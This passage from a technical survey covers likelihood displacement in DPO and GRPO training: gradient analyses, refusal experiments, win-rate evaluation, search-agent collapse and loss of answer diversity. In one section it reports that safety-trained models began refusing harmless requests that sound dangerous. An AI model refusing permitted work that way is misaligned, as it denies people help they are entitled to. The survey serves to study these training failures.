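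The first four therefore can't be necessary for the preferred answer to lose probability during training. They may still make the drop larger, more common or longer-lasting.

Tajwar and colleagues varied the number of prompts in a simplified problem where both answers were sampled from the reference model. With few prompts relative to the model's capacity, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With more prompts, both became less likely, and the probability went to answers outside the dataset.

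They also suggest that model capacity and the contrast between answers explain why preferred answers became less likely in the Pythia model but more likely in Mistral-7B. UltraFeedback often pairs answers from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so its answers are easier to tell apart. But the two runs differed in both dataset and model size, so we can't separate the effects of the two causes.

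Razin and colleagues worked out how other pairs contribute when all answers are single tokens. Suppose $y^+$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$, and another pair in the dataset prefers $\tilde{y}^+$ to $\tilde{y}^-$ on a different prompt. If the hidden embeddings of the two prompts have a positive inner product, as they almost always did, the other pair pushes $y^+$ up or down according to the sign of

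$$\mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde{y}^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde{y}^-] + \pi(\tilde{y}^- \mid x) - \pi(\tilde{y}^+ \mid x)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The push is downward if the two pairs contradict each other, so that one prefers what the other rejects.

Training on another pair can also make the preferred answer less likely when that answer isn't in the other pair. Suppose the preferred answer here is "Sure", and the other pair prefers "Yes" to "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 on this prompt and "No" 0.1, the push on "Sure" is −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2. The other pair makes "Yes" more likely on this prompt too, partly at the expense of "Sure". In Ren's account of squeezing, other pairs also cause the drop, but through the push against their rejected answers rather than the gain of a preferred one.

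*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related spillover in language models. A single training step on one pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. It hardly changed unrelated answers, but it also made responses with similar meanings more likely. The paper suggests that this spillover could lead to displacement in larger datasets. The preferred answer's initial rise is compatible with the one-token runs, in which the preferred token often became more likely before it became less likely.

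Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues use the KL identity from earlier to argue that DPO should make the preferred answers less likely if developers first fine-tune the reference model on them. When they fine-tuned first in their summarization experiment, both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely than they were under the reference model. Without fine-tuning, there was little trend, and the preferred answers stayed more likely than at the start.

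Tajwar and colleagues object that the argument is exact only if the reference model's distribution equals that of the preferred answers in the dataset. This condition fails in many pipelines because the reference model generates both answers in each pair, yet the preferred answers still often become less likely. Even a model fine-tuned on only the preferred answers may not reproduce their distribution.

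The one-token experiment supports this objection. Without the fine-tuning stage, the probability of "Yes" still fell from 0.94 to 0.10 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.86 to 0.28 in Gemma-2B when "No" was the rejected answer. Some of these falls were temporary too. In Llama-3-8B, "Sure" fell from 0.99 to almost zero when "Yes" was the rejected answer, as probability moved to the token " certain", but it had recovered by step 100. Prior fine-tuning may still contribute, since Pang and colleagues also found a clearer decline after it.

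**Unequal gradients.** A different explanation starts from how strongly the loss reacts to each of the two probabilities. The DPO loss depends on $\log \pi_+ - \log \pi_-$, and the derivative of $\log \pi$ is $1/\pi$. With $w = \beta\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is now the margin, this gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_+} = -\frac{w}{\pi_+}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_-} = \frac{w}{\pi_-}, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial L / \partial \pi_-}{\partial L / \partial \pi_+}\right| = \frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-}$$

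At the point in Cho and colleagues' map of the loss where the preferred answer has probability 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.1, the gradient on the rejected probability is four times as large as the gradient on the preferred one. If the rejected probability falls to one in a million while the preferred stays at 0.4, it is 400,000 times as large. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the gradient on the preferred probability vanishes and, if $\beta$ is below one, the gradient on the rejected probability grows without bound.

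Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, concluded from a similar analysis that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones. Yan and colleagues argue that once the preferred answer's own gradient has become weak, its probability falls along with the rejected answer's because the two often share tokens and patterns.

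They illustrated this with a toy model, a three-layer network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses are preferred answers, four are rejected ones, and two never appear in the training pairs. In the main run, the preferred and rejected answers each started with a probability of 0.12. The probability of the preferred answers rose at first but later fell, and the two unseen responses gained probability. The effect was milder than in runs where the preferred answers, the rejected answers or both started at 0.02.

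The toy model is trained on a handful of examples for up to 2,000 epochs, whereas developers often train on preference data only once. Yan and colleagues intend it to exaggerate the effect. They also found unequal gradients in a real language model trained on its own solutions to mathematics problems. The gradient on the rejected probability grew during training, while the gradient on the preferred probability hardly changed.

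That confirms the formula, but it doesn't show that the imbalance causes the fall. Training changes logits, and the imbalance disappears when the gradient is taken with respect to them. Lowering a very small probability by a given amount takes a large change in its logit, which exactly offsets the factor $1/\pi_-$. Yan and colleagues concede in an appendix that the gradients on individual tokens have the same scale for both answers, though they maintain that the imbalance still matters for whole sequences.

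As the margin grows, the upward push on the preferred answer and the downward push on the rejected answer fade by the same factor, so this fading alone doesn't explain why the preferred answer becomes less likely. Yan and colleagues argue that because the two answers are similar, lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the preferred one.

The Bradley-Terry loss has equal and opposite gradients on a reward model's two scores, and Yan and colleagues also argue that this is why reward models avoid the problem. But the DPO loss has equal and opposite gradients on the two log-probabilities, so this property can't be the explanation.

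## When the lost probability does harm

A fall in the preferred answer's probability is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement, and they call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning. Neither definition depends on the size of the fall. In their one-token runs, a shift from "Yes" to " yes" was benign and a shift from "No" to "Yes" was catastrophic.

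For longer answers, the preferred response's own loss hardly matters, because it never had much probability to lose. What matters is the total probability of all acceptable answers:

$$\pi_\theta(A \mid x) = \sum_{y \in A} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $A$ is the set of acceptable answers to prompt $x$. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 80% of the time, and the preferred response is one particular wording of a refusal, with a probability of 2%. If that wording becomes practically impossible and its 2% goes to other refusals, the model still refuses 80% of the time. Even if the whole 2% went to harmful answers, the model would refuse 78% of the time. The refusal rate can only halve if many other refusals become less likely as well. The preferred response's log-probability could fall by the same amount in all of these cases, so it can't tell them apart.

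### Training models to refuse

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement can do real damage by studying refusals of unsafe requests. They chose this setting because a model's possible answers can be sorted into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which is usually hard. They used two chat models that already refused most such requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, with about 370 for training and 65 for testing.

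Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. If both answers were the same type, a reward model chose between them, though choosing at random led to similar results. Razin and colleagues then trained each model with DPO for one pass over its own pairs, which took only about a dozen steps.

The training was meant only to make the models refuse, with no attempt to keep them helpful, but Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. For example, Llama had refused in both of its original answers to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email as an invitation to an "exclusive healthcare community".

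The likely cause is the lack of contrast within the pairs. Because the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on such a pair teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another, as with "No" over "Never", and lowers the probability of a refusal. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, the refusal rates dropped just as they had with the full dataset. They also dropped after training only on pairs of two harmful answers, which is less surprising because the preferred answer in those pairs is harmful.

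Training a fairly safe model on its own answers to improve it is therefore risky, because the more often the model refuses, the more of its pairs consist of two refusals. Developers who repeatedly sample new pairs and train on them can face the same problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which cites the Gemma result, describes the broader problem as one of noisy pairs, whose preference signal is weak or ambiguous. It argues that applying a fixed DPO-style loss to such pairs can backfire.

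### Three changes that prevented the drop

Razin and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with three alternatives. One added a term to the loss for supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer. Another replaced the models' own answers with "gold" pairs, in which human raters had labelled one answer a refusal and the other a non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, meaning those whose two answers the model represents least similarly.

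| Training | Refusal rate | Preferred log-probability, Gemma | Preferred log-probability, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the model's own pairs | Fell sharply | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| With a supervised term | Did not fall | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| Gold pairs | Did not fall | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| Lowest 5% by CHES | Rose more than with the supervised term | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The last two columns give the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses. In the filtered run, Llama's preferred refusals became about a trillion times less likely on average, yet the model refused more often. With the supervised term, the preferred refusals became more likely, but the refusal rate improved less. Anyone who compared the two remedies by this measure would have picked the less effective one.

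A plausible explanation is that pairs with low CHES scores tend to contain one refusal and one harmful answer. Training against the harmful answer also makes similar harmful answers less likely, so the probability lost by the preferred refusal can go to other refusals. When it does, the displacement is harmless regardless of its size.

The runs weren't perfectly comparable. The filtered dataset contained only about 18 pairs, so the model trained much less than in the other runs. Less training could explain why the refusal rate didn't fall, but not why it rose. A run on 18 random pairs would help show how much the selection contributed. Filtering still worked when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. The gold run used a fifth of the learning rate used in the others, and its answers came from many different models, so we can't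 attribute its success to contrast alone. The test of the supervised term was fair, since Razin and colleagues tried three weights for it and used the one that gave the highest refusal rate.

IPO gave similar results. The log-probability of the preferred refusals fell by 73.4 in Gemma and 65.9 in Llama, refusal rates dropped, and filtering prevented the drop.

### Reasons to expect little harm

Most requests to a chatbot have many good answers. A dataset might contain one preferred plan for a week in Rome, but many others are just as good, and a user loses nothing if the model writes one of those instead. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign for such requests.

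A stronger argument is that displacement may help. Squeezing moves probability to the answers that were already most likely. Among a model's answers to the same question, the more probable ones tend to be correct more often. Pushing down unlikely rejected answers could therefore make the model give its best answer more consistently, even if neither response in the pair is that answer.

This can't fully explain DPO's success. If it did, developers could improve a model without preference labels by penalizing any unlikely text. A model's most likely answer can also be wrong, and squeezing would then reinforce the mistake.

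The refusal experiment is also a counterexample. Before training, the models' most likely answers to unsafe requests were mostly refusals, so squeezing should have produced more refusals. Perhaps it didn't because the rejected refusals came from the models themselves and were already fairly likely, whereas squeezing occurs when training lowers the probability of an unlikely option. The argument therefore fits pairs written by other models better than pairs a model wrote itself.

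### Does quality track the preferred answer's likelihood?

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured both during training. They trained two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops widening the margin once it reaches a set size, and tried six settings of each. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 varied prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. They measured quality as the trained model's chance of winning, calculated from the two answers' reward scores with the Bradley-Terry formula.

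A fall in the preferred response's likelihood isn't always bad. The models that won most often usually had a likelihood in the middle of the range rather than at the top. For both model sizes, a curve with a single bend fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability about 25% more closely than a straight line. Models that widened the gap between preferred and rejected responses the most didn't do best either. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps went with worse answers after about 1,000 steps.

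Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a moderate fall to diversity, because models with lower likelihoods used a wider variety of phrases. Length probably doesn't explain the benefit, since the likelihood of preferred responses did not correlate significantly with the length of the models' answers. But these are correlations across settings and stages of training. DPO can both improve a model and lower the likelihood of preferred responses without the fall causing the improvement.

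They also looked for signs that the fall had gone too far. The first is the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when their probabilities are nearly equal and low when one dominates. Suppose the preferred response's next token starts with a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1. As the preferred token falls to 0.5, entropy rises, and the model's samples split more evenly between the two. As it falls further to 0.1, entropy drops because the alternative now dominates. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose and then fell, often turning at the same point as the win probability.

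With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens shrank. The model was then more likely to pick an improbable token, which can make it switch languages in the middle of an answer.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar limit with DPO, IPO and SLiC, another preference method. It reports consistent over-optimization in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Moving somewhat away from the reference model can therefore be useful, but moving further doesn't always help.

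### Facts and mathematics

On questions with few acceptable answers, however, Shi and colleagues found that models did better when they gave preferred responses a higher likelihood. They tested the models on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and scored the overlap between each answer and the correct one. The results were similar when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were correct, so the trend isn't just a matter of phrasing.

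However, the likelihoods were measured on UltraFeedback's preferred responses, not on the factual answers. A low likelihood may indicate that training had changed the model a lot and made it forget facts. In that case, the fall would be a useful warning of the errors but not their cause.

The harm depends on which tokens lose probability. A mathematics problem may have only one correct final answer, but there are usually many ways to write the solution. Suppose a solution contains ten crucial numbers or symbols, the model gives each correct one a probability of 0.98, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. The chance of getting all ten right is 82%. If each probability falls to 0.90, that chance drops to 35%, although the solution's log-probability has fallen by only 0.85. A much larger fall could be harmless if it only affected the choice between "so" and "therefore".

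As described earlier, DPO lowered the probability of correct solutions to school mathematics problems in Pang and colleagues' experiments. The total log-probability doesn't show whether the loss was in the phrasing or the calculations, but measuring how often the model reaches the right answer would.

### Judging by win rate

For open questions there is no single right answer to check. *Preference learning made easy* argues that the right measure for a model trained on preferences is its win rate, the chance that a judge prefers its answer to a competitor's:

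$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\big[P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the competitor, which could be the model from before training.

The proof starts from two requirements. First, when the model and the competitor each always give one fixed answer to a single prompt, the model's score should rise with the chance that the judge prefers its answer. Second, the score should weight answers and prompts by how often they occur. For example, if a model behaves like model A 30% of the time and like model B the rest, its score should be 30% of A's plus 70% of B's. Only the win rate satisfies both requirements, apart from variants that first apply an increasing function to the preference probabilities.

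The likelihood of the preferred responses in the training data doesn't appear in the formula. A model may rarely write those responses, so their likelihood is a poor guide to the answers users will see. The same objection applies to ranking accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. On this view, displacement is harmful only if it makes the model's answers worse.

The refusal experiment still counts as a failure by this standard. Suppose a judge always prefers a refusal to a harmful answer and is otherwise indifferent. Against its original version, the trained Llama model would then have a win rate of

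$$0.5 + \frac{0.334 - 0.744}{2} \approx 0.30$$

if ties count as half a win. So one can detect catastrophic displacement by comparing the trained model's answers with the original's, without looking at log-probabilities at all.

An average win rate can hide rare, serious failures. If a model beats the original on 60% of ordinary prompts but only 30% of unsafe ones, and unsafe prompts make up 5% of the test, its overall win rate is 58.5%. It would look better than the original despite having become much less safe. The proof doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator chooses the prompts. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting results for unsafe prompts separately.

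*Preference learning made easy* recommends using the win rate to choose among saved versions of a model during DPO training. But methods that maximize the win rate directly did worse in practice than the theory suggests because they are hard to optimize.

### Safety training on newer models

The harm in the refusal experiment seems to depend mainly on whether the two answers in a pair differ in the quality that developers care about. A fall in the preferred answer's probability is also more worrying for factual questions than for travel plans, because fewer of the similar answers are acceptable. If the results for Command R carry over to other models, even a useful fall becomes harmful when training continues for too long.

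The refusal experiment used models from 2024 with about 2 and 8 billion parameters. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, tested safety training on a wider range of models, most with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen 3 and Olmo 3. They started from base models without safety training, taught them to follow instructions, and then trained them with DPO on PKU-Safe-RLHF, a public dataset of preference pairs.

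DPO made these models much safer and was among the most effective methods for preventing unsafe answers on four collections of harmful requests, including SORRY-Bench. But the models also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and their other answers got worse. Cherednichenko and Klypa plotted the likelihood of preferred responses for Gemma 2 and found that it fell markedly under DPO.

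This is consistent with the earlier result because the starting models and the pairs were different. A model without safety training has more to learn from examples of safe behaviour than one that already refuses most unsafe requests, and the pairs came from a fixed dataset instead of the model's own answers. The harm also took the opposite form. A shift of probability towards refusals is desirable when someone asks for malware but can be harmful when they ask how to kill a computer process.

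Cherednichenko and Klypa blame the excessive refusals and lower quality partly on the models' drift from the reference. Their method, which penalizes changes in the likelihood of both responses, avoided these problems and was nearly as safe as DPO. However, it also gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of displacement. The comparison also doesn't test what happens when a newer model that already refuses reliably trains on pairs of its own refusals.

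## Group-relative reinforcement learning

For problems with checkable answers, such as math problems, developers can train a model without preference pairs. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same problem, so it is also a relative objective.

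### Scoring an answer against its group

For each question, the model samples a group of answers. Each answer $y_i$ gets a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ to get the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The quantity to maximize is

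$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|} \sum_i \sum_k \min\big(\gamma_{i,k} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\gamma_{i,k},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the answer's length and $\gamma_{i,k}$ is the probability of its $k$-th token under the current model, divided by the probability when the model sampled it. The clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability very far on the basis of one batch of samples.

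The two kinds of push depend on how hard the question is for the model:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The advantages in a group always sum to zero. If all eight answers are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

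Adding the same amount to every reward also leaves the advantages unchanged. So if a reward model scores eight poor answers, the best of them gets a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that right-or-wrong rewards avoid this, because a correct answer can't get a negative advantage however good the rest of the group is.

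### How this differs from preference pairs

In GRPO, the alternatives are the model's own fresh samples that a checker has found wrong, so making them less likely is part of the aim. The rejected response in a preference pair, by contrast, may be perfectly good, and another model may have written it long ago.

The average reward on fresh samples is also an absolute measure, because it is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Every answer is either right or wrong, so lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises the total probability of right ones, as in the earlier example with only "yes" and "no".

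But a training step acts only on the answers in the sample. For a small step, the change in the objective is proportional to

$$\sum_i A_i\, \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Because the advantages sum to zero, lowering the log-probability of all eight sampled answers by the same amount leaves the objective at zero. The correct ones can therefore become less likely without penalty, and the probability they lose can go to answers outside the sample, right or wrong.

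### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested whether this happens. They say that lazy likelihood displacement has occurred for a correct answer $y^+$ if training has improved the objective and, for a small constant $\epsilon \ge 0$,

$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

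With $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary likelihood displacement. With a positive $\epsilon$ it also covers correct answers that barely became more likely.

The researchers tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on MATH, a set of competition problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on harder problems from the AIME competition. Each model wrote eight answers per question, and the researchers kept only questions with both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they applied a single GRPO update, measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers, and reset the model. Because of the reset, training on other questions couldn't affect the measurement, as it can in Ren's account of displacement under DPO.

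The DeepSeek model's correct answers became less likely on a significant share of the questions, and many of the Qwen models' correct answers became only slightly more likely. When Deng and colleagues repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero, the gains were much larger, often several times as large on the questions where they had been smallest. Penalizing wrong answers had therefore been limiting how much more likely the correct ones became.

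After full training, the larger Qwen model still scored higher with GRPO than when it learned from correct answers alone, averaging 41.1% rather than 39.8% on five mathematics benchmarks. The likelihood of correct answers is a poor guide to accuracy here, as it was to refusal rates under DPO.

The questions with the smallest gains often had wrong answers that were nearly right. In one problem, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. One wrong answer lists the primes correctly but then drops 29 and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalizes all of its tokens equally, including the correct list. Other answers were correct but marked wrong because of their format.

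Deng and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty on any token of a wrong answer whose "negative token hidden reward" exceeds a threshold. This figure estimates how much penalizing the token would hold back the probability of the correct answers, and they calculate it by extending Razin and colleagues' analysis of embedding similarity to groups of answers. They base the threshold on how strongly the correct answers reinforce each other.

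In the single-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens made the correct answers gain more on every question. Removing it from equally many random tokens helped much less. The effect on accuracy after full training was smaller:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | With token correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
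| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

All five averages rose, but two of the five benchmarks are very small. The 3B model's whole gain comes from five more correct answers on a 40-problem test and one more on a 30-problem test. Its scores on two larger benchmarks fell.

### Collapse in search agents

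A search agent is a model that writes a query, reads the passages a search engine returns, and then either searches again or answers. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found a much more severe form of displacement in such agents. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the public Search-R1 recipe. With plain GRPO, the reward fell to zero within 300 steps for all four models.

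Their most detailed example has three phases:

| Training steps | Likelihood of correct answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 60 | Nearly constant | Rises |
| About 60 to 120 | Falls slowly | Still rises |
| After about 120 | Falls sharply while gradients surge | Starts to fall, then collapses |

The reward can rise in the second phase because a model can give acceptable answers more often while particular wordings become less likely, as with refusals under DPO. The answers did not get longer, so length doesn't explain the drop in likelihood. The model's token predictions became more spread out, slowly at first and then very fast, until it wrote random tokens.

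Deng and colleagues also ran the single-update test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at different points in training. They used 50 questions and left out those whose answers were all right or all wrong. Between steps 120 and 140, correct answers became less likely on more than half of the questions.

They give two reasons why search agents are so vulnerable. The first is that wrong answers often begin correctly. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of wrong answers retrieved the same documents as a query in a correct answer. In those answers the model had searched well and gone wrong later, but GRPO penalized the first query too. The likelihood of the first query fell faster than that of the text after it.

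The damage probably comes from wrong answers that phrase a good query differently from the correct ones. Training lowers the probability of that phrasing, and because the two phrasings share parameters, the correct answers' phrasing also becomes somewhat less likely. Identical wording isn't enough to cause this. If all eight answers in the earlier example start with the same query, the upward and downward updates to its probability cancel, since $2 \times 1.73 = 6 \times 0.58$.

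The second reason is that retrieved passages don't resemble the model's own writing, so the model gives a lower probability to what it writes after them. This effect grew with each round of searching. Training pushes down unlikely tokens in wrong answers more strongly, which can make correct answers less likely too. The next batch then contains even less likely answers, a loop that Deng and colleagues call a "death spiral".

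Their remedy adds a penalty to the GRPO loss. It applies to answers with an advantage of zero or more, and treats each stretch of text between searches as one action. For the $k$-th token of an action, let $\Delta_k$ be its log-probability under the previous model minus its log-probability now. The penalty for the action is

$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_k \Delta_k > 0\Big] \sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k)$$

averaged over all tokens and multiplied by a weight of 0.2. Suppose the log-probabilities of three tokens change by +0.5, −0.2 and −0.1. The action has become more likely overall, so there is no penalty. If the first change is only +0.1, the action has become less likely and the penalty is 0.3, the sum of the two drops. The penalty is an anchor for the likelihood of correct answers.

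Without the penalty, training of the 3B instruction-tuned model collapsed at around step 200. A weight of 0.01 delayed this to about step 220, and with a weight of 0.2 training was still stable at step 500. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO | With the penalty | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.312 | 0.440 | 41.0% |
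| 3B instruction-tuned | 0.336 | 0.441 | 31.3% |
| 7B base | 0.350 | 0.480 | 37.1% |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 0.396 | 0.483 | 22.0% |

Deng and colleagues report a gain of 45.2% for the 3B base model, but the gain calculated from their scores is 41.0%. The 45.2% figure would be correct as the gain over PPO, an older algorithm that scored 0.303. The model also needed a variant with a smaller penalty for drops in the probability of the final answer's tokens, because it tended to search only once. With the standard penalty, it scored 0.360.

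The GRPO scores come from Search-R1's best checkpoints before collapse, so the gains over them come partly from being able to train for longer. PPO, which estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average, is more stable in this setting. The gain over PPO's score of 0.431 for the 7B base model is only 11%.

### Did displacement cause the collapse?

Likelihood fell before the reward did, and preventing the fall in likelihood prevented the collapse, which is evidence that displacement was the cause. But the penalty also keeps the model closer to its previous version, which could reduce instability from other causes. An equally strong penalty on randomly chosen tokens would be a useful control.

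There are several rival explanations:

- **Software mismatch.** Developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that this mismatch grows during training and that repeatedly halving the learning rate keeps it under control. Deng and colleagues object that a mismatch doesn't explain why PPO is more stable.
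- **Drift from the sampling model.** *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) blames a sharp fall in the ratio $\gamma$. Its remedy, a penalty on divergence from the previous model, improved on Search-R1 by 10.6 points. A falling ratio means that sampled tokens have become less likely, so this is close to another description of displacement.
- **Giving up.** In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), the agent stopped answering, because no answer cost the same as a wrong one. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. Small penalties for skipping a search or an answer fixed the problem.

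These may be different failures that look alike on a reward curve. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) lists others, including answers that degenerate into one template regardless of the question.

Whether penalizing unlikely wrong answers causes collapse is also unclear. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) supports part of Deng and colleagues' account, finding that a model trained for many steps on old samples collapsed after excessive suppression of low-reward answers. But *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) found that restricting the penalties on unlikely tokens made predictions more spread out and led to collapse.

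That result fits the earlier softmax calculation, in which penalizing a likely option spreads probability out. If training drops the penalties on unlikely tokens, most of the remaining penalties have this spreading effect. The search agents' predictions also became more spread out before they collapsed, so the squeezing effect alone can't explain the failure.

### Success within many attempts

Squeezing is a more plausible cause of another problem, in which the model keeps giving good answers but loses alternative ways of reaching them. The usual measure is pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that always solves half the problems and never the others has a pass@1 and a pass@32 of 50%. One that solves every problem 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@32 of 97%. Pass@$k$ for a large $k$ therefore indicates how many problems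 the model can solve at least occasionally.

In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models with GRPO, and all three improved at pass@1. The average rate of success within many attempts fell from 55.1% to 43.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but by only 1.4 and 0.4 points for the two Qwen models.

They attribute the losses to a feedback loop. Raising the probability of one correct answer lowers the probabilities of the alternatives, and squeezing keeps them low when training penalizes wrong answers. Once the model rarely samples a valid method, training can hardly reinforce it.

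Squeezing does occur in this kind of training. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) multiplied the penalty on some tokens in wrong answers by five. Predictions became more concentrated when they did this to the least likely 20% of tokens, and more spread out when they did it to the most likely 20%.

However, a model can lose variety without squeezing. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a small simulation with three correct answers that start equally likely. By chance, the model samples one more often, so GRPO reinforces it more, and eventually it dominates. The total probability of correct answers stays high throughout.

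**Anchored Policy Optimization.** Wang and colleagues' remedy changes what happens when an answer is wrong. For each token $y_t$ of a wrong answer, training lowers

$$1.05\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)} - 0.1\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S} \pi_\theta(k)}{\sum_{k \in S} \pi_{\text{ref}}(k)}$$

where $S$ contains the reference model's eight most likely tokens at that position, except $y_t$ itself. The first term pushes the wrong token down. The second pulls probability towards tokens that the reference model considered plausible. Each cell in the table gives pass@1, followed by success within 16 or 256 attempts, averaged over five benchmarks:

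| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 / 71.9 | 27.7 / 77.0 | 18.8 / 55.1 |
| GRPO | 42.7 / 70.6 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 25.1 / 43.8 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 37.8 / 72.9 | 44.5 / 75.1 | 22.0 / 47.0 |
| Anchored Policy Optimization | 43.6 / 73.4 | 50.7 / 78.1 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

Anchored Policy Optimization did better than GRPO on both measures for all three models, but Llama regained only 3.3 of the 11.3 points it had lost. This limited recovery may be due to the method's formula, in which the pull on each token's logit is proportional to the token's current probability. A plausible token at 0.1% gets a pull 500 times weaker than one at 50%. The method can therefore keep probability within the plausible set, but it can do little to restore a token whose probability is already close to zero.

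**Steering probability squeezing.** Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, alternate GRPO with short phases in which the model learns to reproduce a selection of its own earlier answers, favouring unlikely ones. This pushes some probability back towards answers that GRPO had made rare. They tested two Qwen2.5-Math models on five sets of competition problems, with three sizes of training data. Averaging their pass@128 scores over the five sets gives:

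| Model | Training questions | Before training | GRPO | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3,000 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 42.0% |
| 1.5B | 5,000 | 40.0% | 36.0% | 45.3% |
| 1.5B | 10,000 | 40.0% | 37.3% | 45.3% |
| 7B | 3,000 | 34.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| 7B | 5,000 | 34.7% | 50.7% | 48.7% |
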